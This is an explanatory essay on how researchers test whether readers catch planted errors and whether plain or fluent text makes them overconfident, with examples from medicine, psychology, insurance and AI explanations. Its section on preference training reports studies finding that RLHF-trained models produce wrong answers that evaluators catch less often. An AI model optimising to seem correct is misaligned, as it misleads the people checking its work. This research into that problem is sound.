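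## Measuring whether readers catch errors

To measure whether readers would notice an error, such as the wrong kidney being named in a report, researchers need texts whose errors they already know about. The simplest way to get such texts is to plant the errors. A comprehension test can't show whether readers would notice them.

### Planting errors in both versions

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether parents would notice a wrong dose in the instructions for a child's medicine. A tester takes one correct instruction and makes four versions of it (the doses are invented):

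| | Correct | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 mg/kg per dose. Weight 20 kg. Dose: 300 mg. | 15 mg/kg per dose. Weight 20 kg. Dose: 400 mg. |
| Simplified | Give your child 300 mg each time. | Give your child 400 mg each time. |

A parent can find the error in the original by multiplying 15 by 20, but not in the simplified version, which omits the numbers needed for the check. "Your child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg for each kilogram, so give 400 mg" would be almost as easy to read and would still let a parent find the error.

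The tester makes perhaps 40 items like this one and assigns each parent at random to the original or the simplified wording. If parents could choose, those who were good with numbers might pick the original and make it look better than it is. Each parent sees only one version of an item, since anyone who had seen both 300 mg and 400 mg would know something was wrong. Many of the items are correct, so that parents who reject everything don't look like good checkers. Before the test, a pharmacist confirms that the items meant to be correct are correct and that the simplifier hasn't repaired any planted errors.

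Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught errors in trivia questions more often when errors were more common. So a test in which half the doses are wrong will probably overstate how often parents would notice an error at home, where nearly every instruction is right. It can still show which wording makes errors easier to catch, as long as both wordings are tested with the same share of errors.

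In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 125 people caught errors in AI solutions to grade-school maths problems. They varied the layout of the solutions but kept the reasoning the same. They planted nine types of error, including miscalculations, missing steps and wrong units. Each person reviewed ten solutions in one layout, judged whether each was correct, and had to point to the faulty step if it wasn't. People detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text and 85.6% in an interactive diagram of the calculation. They were also faster with the diagram, taking 57.9 seconds per question compared with 64.7 for text.

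So a presentation that is easier to follow can help readers catch errors if it keeps every step. The study provides much less evidence about false alarms, because its solutions came from a pool of 450 flawed and only 50 correct ones.

### More correct judgments, fewer errors caught

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group of readers judges the answers with the original explanations, and another group judges them with simplified ones. These numbers are invented:

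| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 (85%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| Correct judgments, out of 100 | 82 | 86 |
| Balanced score | 77.5% | 68.75% |

Accuracy rises from 82% to 86%, although readers of the simplified explanations catch far fewer errors. Accuracy counts every answer equally, so the 80 right answers outweigh the 20 wrong ones. The balanced score averages the first two percentages to give right and wrong answers equal weight. It falls from (85 + 70) ÷ 2 = 77.5 to (97.5 + 40) ÷ 2 = 68.75 with the simplified explanations. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have an accuracy of 80% but a balanced score of only 50%.

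Readers accept 74 answers with the original explanations and 90 with the simplified ones. The number of wrong answers they accept doubles from 6 to 12, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 8% to 13%.

Which explanation has the higher accuracy depends on how often the AI system is right. If readers kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates, the simplified explanations would have the higher accuracy only when the system got more than about 71% of its answers right. A better AI system could therefore make the simplified explanations look like an improvement even if readers checked no better than before.

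The balanced score isn't enough to choose between the versions, because the two kinds of mistake may do different amounts of harm. With the simplified explanations, readers reject ten fewer right answers but accept six more wrong ones. The simplified version is therefore the worse choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it usually would when the answer is a child's dose.

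A balanced score can fall because readers have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they have become more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two causes with a number called d′ (d-prime). This is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong answers, after both are converted to positions on a bell curve. For the original explanations, d′ is 1.04 − (−0.52) = 1.56. For the simplified ones, it is 1.96 − 0.25 = 1.71, but it would be 1.53 if readers had accepted one fewer right answer. These readers can tell right from wrong about equally well with either explanation, but the simplified one makes them more willing to accept any answer.

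A warning to be careful might help readers who have become too trusting, but it won't help a parent whose instructions no longer include the child's weight.

### A balanced score for AI explanations

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, built a balanced score for *error verifiability*, their term for how well an AI system's justification lets a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. The score also takes into account how the answer looks without any justification, because some wrong answers are obvious on their own.

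A rater first judges each answer from the question and the answer alone. That divides the answers into four groups, or cells, and in each one the justification has a different job:

| Cell | Judgment from the answer alone | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that looks right (FP) | Accepted | Exposes the error |
| Wrong answer that looks wrong (TN) | Rejected | Leaves the error visible |
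| Right answer that looks wrong (FN) | Rejected | Shows that the answer is right |
| Right answer that looks right (TP) | Accepted | Raises no false doubts |

A rater then judges the answers with their justifications. The score for each cell is the share of these judgments that are correct, and the overall score is the average of the four:

v<sub>bal</sub> = (v<sub>FP</sub> + v<sub>TN</sub> + v<sub>FN</sub> + v<sub>TP</sub>) ÷ 4

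On grade-school maths, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had cell scores of 0.562, 0.781, 0.809 and 0.938, an average of 0.773. Raters shown its justifications rejected just over half of the wrong answers that looked right.

### Students and AI raters

Nearly all the ratings came from three inexpensive AI models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates to test whether these models judged as people do. They chose 40 competition maths problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with justifications, and never saw the same problem twice. Students had up to four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

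The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is weak evidence that justifications do harm, but the result suggests that justifications gave these students little help. However, these students were not very weak readers. They had passed a screening test in which they checked AI solutions to similar problems, and they could often work out for themselves whether an answer was right.

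AI raters that had to answer at once gained much more, partly because of how the problems were selected. They were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% of the time with the justification. The researchers had used quick AI judgments to sort the problems into groups, so about half were problems that a quick judgment got wrong. This lowered the 55.0% figure and made the gain larger than it would be on ordinary problems. When the AI raters could reason before judging the answer alone, they were right 85.0% of the time.

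For their other experiments, Zhu and colleagues let the raters reason when shown only the answer and made them reply immediately when shown the justification, because these settings best matched the students' judgments. The agreement with the students would be better described as moderate, though they call it high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 and 0.50 in the two settings. If two raters each accept half of the answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of them.

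The students also saw only competition problems with the models' own justifications, not the simplified versions. The results on simplified wording therefore come entirely from AI raters. People may trust a text more because it feels easy to read, and AI raters may not react that way.

### What happened when a model simplified the wording

For the "Simplified" rewrites in this study, Zhu and colleagues told a model to make each justification more concise by removing filler phrases, repeated facts and restatements of the question. The model had to keep every distinct reasoning step, every number and the final answer. It didn't have to replace technical words or write for a beginner, so the rewrites differ from a plain-language leaflet.

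On grade-school maths, this lowered the score for all three models whose justifications they tested:

| Change in score after simplifying | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that look right | −0.190 | −0.099 | −0.174 |
| Wrong answers that look wrong | +0.024 | −0.006 | −0.010 |
| Right answers that look wrong | −0.141 | −0.106 | −0.059 |
| Right answers that look right | −0.015 | −0.026 | +0.009 |
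| Balanced score | −0.080 | −0.059 | −0.058 |

The raters also rejected more of the right answers that look wrong, so greater trust alone does not explain the loss. Nearly all of the loss is in the two cells where the answer by itself gives a misleading impression. The shorter justifications did less to correct that impression, whether it made a wrong answer look right or a right answer look wrong.

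One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that restatements contain information that helps readers catch errors. For example, a problem might read "Tom has 12 apples and gives a third of them to Ann. How many are left?" and its justification might read "We know that Tom gives Ann 3 apples. 12 − 3 = 9, so he has 9 left." The first sentence of the justification restates the question wrongly, and a reader can see the mistake by comparing the two. A simplifier that removes restatements leaves "12 − 3 = 9", which is correct arithmetic. To find the mistake, the reader then has to work out where the 3 came from.

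Elsewhere the effects were small or mixed. The balanced score changed by +0.002, −0.017 and +0.020 on competition maths, and by between −0.011 and +0.043 on two sets of factual questions. Raters who read the simplified justifications for Llama's competition answers rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, so simplifying had made them stricter.

The size of the loss in grade-school maths is uncertain. Tulu's unedited justifications for these problems score 0.839 in one part of the paper, 0.788 in another and 0.757 in a third, perhaps because the samples of answers differed. That spread is as large as the biggest effect of simplifying. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, and in those all three models scored lower after simplifying.

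The rewriting itself may also have caused some of the drop in scores. Tulu, a small model, rewrote all the justifications, and its rewrites in two other styles (numbered steps and formal prose) also lowered all three models' scores on grade-school problems, though by less. Brevity had no consistent effect. When the researchers picked the shortest of five answers to each competition problem, the score fell by 0.104 for Tulu and rose by 0.051 for OLMo 2.

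### Why preference training can hide errors

Developers often train a model on people's preferences. A person picks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like it. If the person misses an error, the wrong answer can win, and training then reinforces whatever made it look right, such as a confident tone or a tidy argument. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly shape how people evaluate AI text and can mask factual mistakes.

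*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, affects people's ability to catch errors. After RLHF, evaluators misjudged 45.7% of the model's programs, up from 31.3%, and accepted many more of the wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

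Zhu and colleagues followed two models through the stages of training. The table shows Tulu's results on grade-school maths after training on example answers and again after preference training.

| | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that were right | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Score for wrong answers that look right | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Score for wrong answers that look wrong | 0.872 | 0.824 |
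| Score for right answers that look wrong | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Score for right answers that look right | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced score | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The model made fewer mistakes, but raters caught a smaller share of them. The results were similar across both models and four sets of questions. After preference training, 14 of the 16 scores for wrong answers fell, while 14 of the 16 for right answers rose. Raters had become more willing to accept any answer, as in the example with 100 answers. The balanced score rose in six of the eight comparisons because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones.

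Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent and so removes cues that they are wrong. Another explanation is that the better-trained model no longer made easy mistakes, and the remaining ones were harder for anyone to spot. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

A reader may still be better off with the preference-trained model. If half of Tulu's wrong answers looked right and half looked wrong, raters would falsely accept about 7 of every 100 answers before preference training and about 5 after it. The danger is greater for someone who uses the justification to decide which answers to double-check.

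The gap was wider for stronger models. DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% of the grade-school problems right, but raters rejected only 7% of its wrong answers that looked right, compared with 47% for the much weaker OLMo 2. The exact figures are uncertain because a model that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers to score, and some of those may be right answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key. All the models in the study are much less capable than those of late 2026. Some developers now train models against a small verifier to make errors easier to catch.

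### Adding information from outside

If simpler wording doesn't expose errors, extra information might. Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of adding it, and neither changed the final answer.

In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the main answer to a question with several alternative answers, noting where they differ and which steps look doubtful. It then rewrites the justification to show those doubts. If one solution to the apple problem subtracts 3 and four others subtract 4, the model would add a warning about that step.

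The method raised the balanced score for all three models on both sets of maths problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. For Tulu's grade-school answers, the share of right-looking wrong answers that raters rejected rose from 42% to 61%.

Comparing answers didn't work reliably on factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw confident but false answers, it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069, and raters rejected only about 20% of the wrong answers that look right, down from 42%. This is probably because a model can repeat the same false claim in every answer, so the answers agree and the error looks better supported.

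In *oracle-rephrase*, the first model lists the factual claims in its justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then rewrites the justification with a visible note beside every claim that the stronger model did not mark as correct. This raised the score in all six tests on factual questions, by 0.026 to 0.086.

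Even so, many errors got through. For Llama's answers to academic questions, raters rejected only 51% of the wrong answers that look right, up from 29%. The method also needs a checker that knows more than the writer, and anyone with such a checker could often just ask it the original question. Notes like these, or arguments for and against an answer, are most useful when the checker can judge single claims more reliably than it can answer the whole question.

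Making the text sound less certain did not have the same effect. When a model added expressions of doubt to the answers it was least confident about, the score usually rose by less than 0.02. Adding doubt to every answer worked about as well, because the models' confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

### Errors that patients find

Patients bring outside information when they read their notes. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, about one in five note readers perceived a mistake, and 42% of those readers called the worst one somewhat or very serious. The researchers then classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, placing some in more than one category.

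| What the mistake concerned | Descriptions, out of 356 |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 98 |
| Medical history | 85 |
| Medications or allergies | 50 |
| Tests, procedures or results | 30 |
| Physical examination | 24 |
| Something that did not happen at the visit | 24 |
| Another patient's information | 23 |
| Left and right | 12 |

Many of these errors concerned things patients had seen or felt for themselves. One patient, who had spent five days emptying the drain from a hip incision, read that the surgeon had closed it without a drain. A woman found a reference to her left testicle. Another patient had a history of DCIS, an early breast cancer confined to the milk ducts, but the notes listed it as "disseminated cancer", and another physician sent condolences. Someone may have expanded the abbreviation wrongly, which is also a risk when a simplifier replaces medical terms with everyday ones.

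Medical knowledge also seems to help. Among people who worked in health care, 31% reported a mistake, compared with 19% of others. People who had read at least four notes reported mistakes more often than those who had read one (27% compared with 10%), but they also had more chances to find one.

Later studies show the same kinds of error. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* found that 590 of the 1,655 comments patients attached to their records concerned errors, missing information or disagreements. One read, "It's the left foot, not the right as it says in the note." *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* found that the most serious errors people reported were most often about their medical history.

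*Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* surveyed patients in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Almost half of all respondents reported errors, and the share in Sweden was more than twice that in Estonia. Swedish patients could read much of their record, whereas Estonian patients saw only a summary of their care, and the researchers think this probably influenced the difference. A summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong, but it also leaves out details that patients could have recognised as wrong. The survey can't show which matters more.

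Errors that readers notice can still go uncorrected. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review, describes a survey in which 28% of adolescents had found an error in their records, and most of those who had did nothing about it. In another study, 56% of the parents who found an error in a child's record reported it. Some patients who wrote to Bell and colleagues had repeatedly asked for corrections without success.

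Unlike planted-error tests, these surveys have no list of known errors to check readers' answers against. Researchers could approximate one by recording visits and comparing the recordings with the notes. Bell and colleagues mention a study that did this with actors posing as patients and found that doctors had documented findings from examinations that never took place. If researchers recorded real visits and asked the patients to check their notes, they could calculate how often patients detect errors about what happened during the visit.

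### Noticing what you already know

Most people asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* summarises the original 1981 experiments, in which people answered 52.3% of distorted questions as if they were sound, despite a warning that some might be faulty. When they judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%.

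The best-supported explanation for why readers miss errors is that they check what they read in two stages. They first compare it roughly with what they remember, and look closely only if something seems not to fit. In the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", Moses fits well enough because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God and has a story involving water. Hardly anyone misses the error if the question names Nixon instead.

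This also explains why readers catch errors about their own lives. The patient who lost her right kidney can catch the word "left" because it conflicts with what she remembers. Plain wording makes that conflict easier to see, but it doesn't help her catch a wrong measurement of her liver, because she has no memory to compare it with.

Even knowledgeable readers can miss errors, though. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave biology and history graduate students questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). Students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. According to The Conversation, biology students will sometimes try to answer "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

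In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) made people answer quickly while holding other information in mind, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. Some people caught the error in a question even in their rushed first answer. Those who missed it were less confident than they were about questions without an error, so they seem to have half-noticed that something was wrong. Both results complicate the idea that people miss these errors because they don't stop to think.

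Readers were much more likely to miss a wrong word when it closely resembled the right one, as Moses resembles Noah. For example, they are more likely to accept that Snow White lost a glass slipper at the ball than that Pocahontas did. This is a problem for simplified text, because a careless simplifier usually replaces a phrase with one close to it in meaning, such as "not swollen" with "healthy".

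### Does hard-to-read text make people more careful?

If people miss errors when a text is easy to read, making it harder to read might help people catch them. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested this on 32 students, who read the Moses question in either black Arial or a grey script font. The students also answered an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Their instructions were to write "can't say" if a question had no correct answer.

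| | Easy font (17 students) | Hard font (15 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "two" to the Moses question | 88% | 53% |
| Answered "can't say" to the Moses question | 6% | 40% |
| Answered "Switzerland" to the ordinary question | 88% | 53% |

The hard font helped students notice the false premise, but it also made them doubt a correct answer. Averaged over the two questions, whose correct answers were "can't say" and "Switzerland", the share of correct answers was 47% with either font. In a second experiment, 60 students read a question about Joshua, instead of Jonah, being swallowed by a whale. The same average was 43% with the easy font and 45% with the hard one. The hard font seems to have made readers more suspicious but no better at telling a sound question from a faulty one.

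A small student replication, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), found a weaker version of the main result. Of the 51 people in its main analysis, 92% gave the Moses answer in the easy font and 69% in the hard one (p = 0.04). The analysis did not cover the ordinary question, so it can't show whether the hard font improved judgment or only increased doubt. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* makes a similar criticism of earlier research on hard-to-read reasoning problems, which reported only the proportion of correct answers.

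Larger studies found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts on trick problems. A well-known experiment had suggested that such fonts help people solve maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer and Frederick, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) updated the analysis and estimated the effect at −0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. It also tested 310 people and found strong evidence against a benefit for verbal trick problems, which often include questions like the one about Moses.

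None of this supports leaving a text full of jargon to keep readers alert. Readers who make the effort can still compare words in a strange font with what they know, but a patient who doesn't know the word "nephrectomy" can't check a claim that uses it, however carefully she reads.

Telling people to reflect worked better than using an ugly font. In a second experiment with 311 people, Sirota and colleagues found that simple instructions to reflect on the verbal problems substantially increased the number people solved. But every problem was a trick question, so the experiment can't show whether the same instructions would also make readers reject correct text.

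## Measuring whether easy text makes readers overconfident

Missing an error does less harm if the reader is unsure enough to ask someone. A parent who half doubts the dose on a leaflet will probably ring the pharmacist before giving it. If plain wording removes the doubt but leaves the error, the parent gives the wrong dose. Tests of simplified text should therefore record how sure readers are as well as how often they are right.

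### Calculating overconfidence

Suppose a tester shows readers true and false statements about a medicine. After judging each one, readers say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). These results are invented:

| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 60% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 65% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 5 points | 15 points |

Readers of the simplified version know more and are also more overconfident, because their confidence rose by 20 points and their accuracy by only 10.

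Overconfidence in some judgments can cancel out underconfidence in others when they are averaged, so researchers often group judgments by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each group. Suppose readers of the original made half of their judgments at 80% confidence and got 66% of those right, and made the other half at 50% confidence and got 54% right. They were 14 points overconfident in the first group and 4 points underconfident in the second, so their average error, called the expected calibration error, was 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9 points. Suppose readers of the simplified version made half of their judgments at 95% confidence and got 76% right, and made the other half at 75% confidence and got 64% right. Their expected calibration error was 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 11 = 15 points.

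Whether this overconfidence does harm depends on whether readers can get help. With nobody to ask, readers of the simplified version are better off, because they act on 30 wrong judgments in every 100 instead of 40. But suppose both groups ask a pharmacist, who is always right, about any statement they are less than 90% sure of. Readers of the original ask about all 100 statements and act on no errors. Readers of the simplified version ask about 50, rely on their own judgment for the rest, and get 12 of those wrong, though the pharmacist has half as many questions to answer.

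### Trusting the text, trusting yourself and asking an expert

Psychologists use the term *easiness effect* for people's tendency to accept claims more readily, and trust their own judgment of them more, when the claims are easy to read. Their experiments usually measure how credible readers find the text, how sure they are of their own judgment, and whether they still want to ask an expert. One of these can change without the others. For example, a patient may find a leaflet credible and still want to talk to a doctor.

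None of the three compares readers' confidence with their accuracy, so none measures overconfidence. It is good that readers find a correct leaflet credible, and readers who understand it better have some reason to trust their own judgment more.

In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues ran two experiments in which lay people read arguments for medical claims. The easy arguments used everyday words in place of the technical terms that filled the difficult ones. Easy arguments persuaded readers more, made them surer of their own evaluation and left them less inclined to turn to an expert. Scharrer later described the effects of easiness on how people evaluate claims as medium to large.

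The researchers made up the claims so that nobody would have heard of them, but this also meant the experiments couldn't test whether readers' confidence exceeded their knowledge of the facts. Scharrer and colleagues argue that the extra confidence is unjustified because judging a medical claim takes expertise that no short text can provide. But someone who can follow an argument is better able to spot a bad one, so a little more confidence may be reasonable.

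### Popular articles compared with expert ones

*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a 2017 study in which Scharrer and three colleagues used real articles. Seventy-three Germans with varied educational backgrounds imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked them about a claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read four articles on different claims, two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*, and two from outlets for experts, such as *Springer Medizin*. The researchers reprinted the articles word for word but hid where they came from.

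Readers found both kinds of article credible. After a popular article, they agreed more with the claim, were more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016) quotes the team's explanation that simplified accounts may give "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture".

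Using real articles makes the result more relevant to everyday reading, but the articles differ in more than how easy they are to read. The expert digests kept technical details that a tabloid would leave out. A tabloid may also state a finding more firmly, choose a more striking one, or omit the fact that a trial had few patients. A reader who learns that a trial was small and decides to ask a doctor is responding sensibly to the evidence, and would do the same if the warning were in plain words. The study therefore shows how popular articles affect readers, but not how much of the effect is due to easy wording.

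### Changing only the wording

In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) controlled the wording more tightly. They recruited 43 students who firmly believed that people are causing climate change and were not studying a related science. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, two easy and two difficult. The difficult versions used technical terms and abbreviations that the easy ones translated. The claim was always in plain words, so only the supporting argument became harder to follow.

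| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Easy | Difficult | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim after reading | 4.40 | 3.87 | 0.15 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 | 0.31 |
| Trust in one's own judgment | 3.95 | 3.28 | 0.15 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 | 0.14 |

Partial eta squared is the share of variation associated with the wording, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. Values of 0.14 or more are conventionally considered large. The paper's results section has the difference in the last row backwards, but the averages and the discussion both indicate that students wanted an expert less after an easy text.

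All of these effects came from claims that fitted what the students already believed, such as that methane from human activity is a major cause of warming. When a text attributed warming to the sun or the earth's orbit, easy wording made no detectable difference, although 43 people are too few to rule out a small one. Easy wording therefore raised the students' confidence mainly in claims that match the scientific consensus, which is hardly harmful, but the same effect would be harmful in people whose existing beliefs are wrong.

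Difficult text can also make readers doubt a claim. The students had rated the claims before reading, and the published averages imply that agreement rose by about 0.3 points after an easy text and fell by about 0.2 after a difficult one. Both versions argued for the claim, so the jargon seems to have made the students doubt it. A hospital that replaces an unreadable leaflet may be removing unfair distrust as well as creating unearned trust, and comparing only the two leaflets can't separate these effects.

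### Studies that found less

The largest study, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), found no easiness effect on the credibility of either the text or its author. The researchers gave 1,467 lay readers four short research summaries each, varying how easy the summaries were and, separately, how scientific the style was. A more scientific style made both text and author seem more trustworthy. The研究 was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan beforehand, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. *Ideally Easy and Scientific?* (2023), a conference version of the study, describes the sample as members of the German general public, a much broader group than Scharrer's students.

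This is strong evidence against a general effect on credibility. It doesn't settle the other two questions, because the reported results cover only trust in the text and its author. People might find two summaries equally trustworthy but feel better able to judge the one they can follow.

Some of the same researchers had found an easiness effect two years earlier. In another preregistered study, *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth*, Kerwer and colleagues (2021) had 166 people read psychologists' scientific abstracts and plain language summaries. Readers found the plain summaries easier and understood the content more correctly, so at least part of any extra confidence was justified. They rated the plain summaries as more credible and felt more able to decide without an expert, but were also more interested in reading the full article, which suggests that easy text doesn't simply end people's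 curiosity.

The two studies may disagree about credibility because the teams simplified the text differently. Plain language summaries are usually longer than abstracts and include more about why the research matters, so the 2017 study, which compared the two, mixed easiness with content. Jonas and colleagues varied easiness separately from scientific style. Scharrer's difficult texts were also unusually hard. In a pilot test, comprehensibility ratings for the easy and difficult versions differed by 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations, far more than a typical rewrite would achieve.

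### The Cologne video study

For their 2025 paper *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, psychologists in Cologne turned four of the studies that Kerwer's team had used into animated videos of about two minutes each. 179 non-psychology students watched either four videos narrated in plain language or four narrated with the original abstracts. The students rated how far they agreed that they could understand the summary, that it was trustworthy, that they could judge whether the study was true, and that they could make a decision without further information.

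| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain video | Original abstract video |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| Trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Able to judge the study | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| Able to decide without more information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the last could easily be due to chance. Nobody tested the students on the content, so "comprehensible" means only that they felt they understood it. Their confidence that they could judge the study went up with the plain videos, but the average student still leaned towards disagreeing that they could. The ratings can't show whether that confidence was too high.

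### Do warnings help?

About half of the Cologne students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about the causes and dangers of the easiness effect and ways to resist it. The video made no detectable difference to trust in the summaries, which averaged 4.75 with it and 4.90 without, or to confidence in judging the study, which averaged 3.26 with it and 3.33 without. Students watched at home and may not have paid attention. Videos that have reduced other biases usually lasted about half an hour and worked through everyday examples.

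The Cologne paper also reviews earlier attempts by Scharrer's group, none of which removed the effect:

| What readers learned | What happened |
|---|---|
| The claim is controversial | Agreement and trust in their own decision depended less on easiness, but credibility and the wish for an expert still did |
| The topic is complex | The effect shrank but remained |
| The source is not credible | The effect remained |
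| Fact-checkers dispute the text | Readers trusted all the texts less and wanted experts more, but easy texts still persuaded them more |

The fact-checkers' label did some good because the texts in that experiment were false. A label that lowers trust in any text, true or false, would do harm on an accurate leaflet, much as the ugly font made students doubt the correct answer, Switzerland. A hospital usually doesn't know which of its leaflets contain an error, so it can't label only those.

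Readers may also find it hard to correct for an influence they don't notice. When the climate students explained their judgments, about a third mentioned that a difficult text was hard to understand, but only a few mentioned that an easy text was easy to understand. As with the flags for tax guidance, a specific warning about the claim would probably help more than a general warning about easy text.

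### What people expect their insurance to cover

Overconfidence about what a contract covers can cost people money. Van Boom, Desmet and Van Dam (2016), in *If It's Easy to Read, It's Easy to Claim*, gave 1,542 Dutch adults either the old terms of a real car insurance policy or the insurer's plainer new ones. Participants imagined skidding on ice and hitting another car, then estimated how much of the damage the insurer would pay for. On a scale where 4 meant more than half and 5 meant everything, the average was 4.53 with the old terms and 4.67 with the plain ones. The difference was small, and wording accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

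The insurer then refused to pay, citing "reckless driving", which both versions of the terms excluded but did not define. People who had expected more cover were more willing to complain or go to court, but those who read the plain terms were no more willing than those who read the other version.

Van Boom and colleagues deliberately chose an unclear case, so that better understanding of the terms couldn't explain a difference in expectations. But without a right answer, nobody can say that the higher estimate was less accurate. European consumer law requires courts to read ambiguous terms in the consumer's favour, so the more hopeful readers may even have been right. The plain version was also a third longer (about 2,580 words instead of 1,940), and its length might have reassured people as much as its wording did.

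A newer insurance study did have right answers, although it compared policy text with no text instead of testing a simplified version. In *Read But Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) asked 2,440 US homeowners whether a typical policy would cover various losses. Some saw the relevant section of the standard policy, and the others relied on what they already believed. People who saw the text were more confident, but they were more accurate in three of the seven cases, less accurate in three, and about the same in one. Averaged across the cases, 48% were right with the text and 50% without it.

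Accuracy dropped most in a case where the owner saw a switch spark and stopped using it, but it later caused a fire. The policy excludes losses from "neglect", which it defines as failing to protect the property during or after a loss, so the fire was covered. Only 21% of people who saw the policy text got this right, compared with 53% of those who didn't. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that many readers stopped, or stopped reading carefully, once they thought they had the answer. A plain version that said "We do not cover neglect" and left out the definition would mislead even careful readers.

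### Longer AI explanations

People also trust AI answers more when the explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that an AI system had correctly answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects and trivia. These people were weaker readers, since when they overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

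One experiment compared explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident with the short explanations than with no reasons, and most confident with the long ones.

Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. If ties count as half, readers in the invented medicine test would score 0.56 with the original and 0.57 with the simplified version,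 so their extra confidence would hardly help them choose which judgments to check.

The scores were low partly because the researchers varied how sure the AI sounded regardless of whether it was right, so its tone was often misleading. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, which is still close to guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information that the models had. These models are several generations old, and people may respond differently to the fuller explanations of current ones.

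### Why easy text and long text can have the same effect

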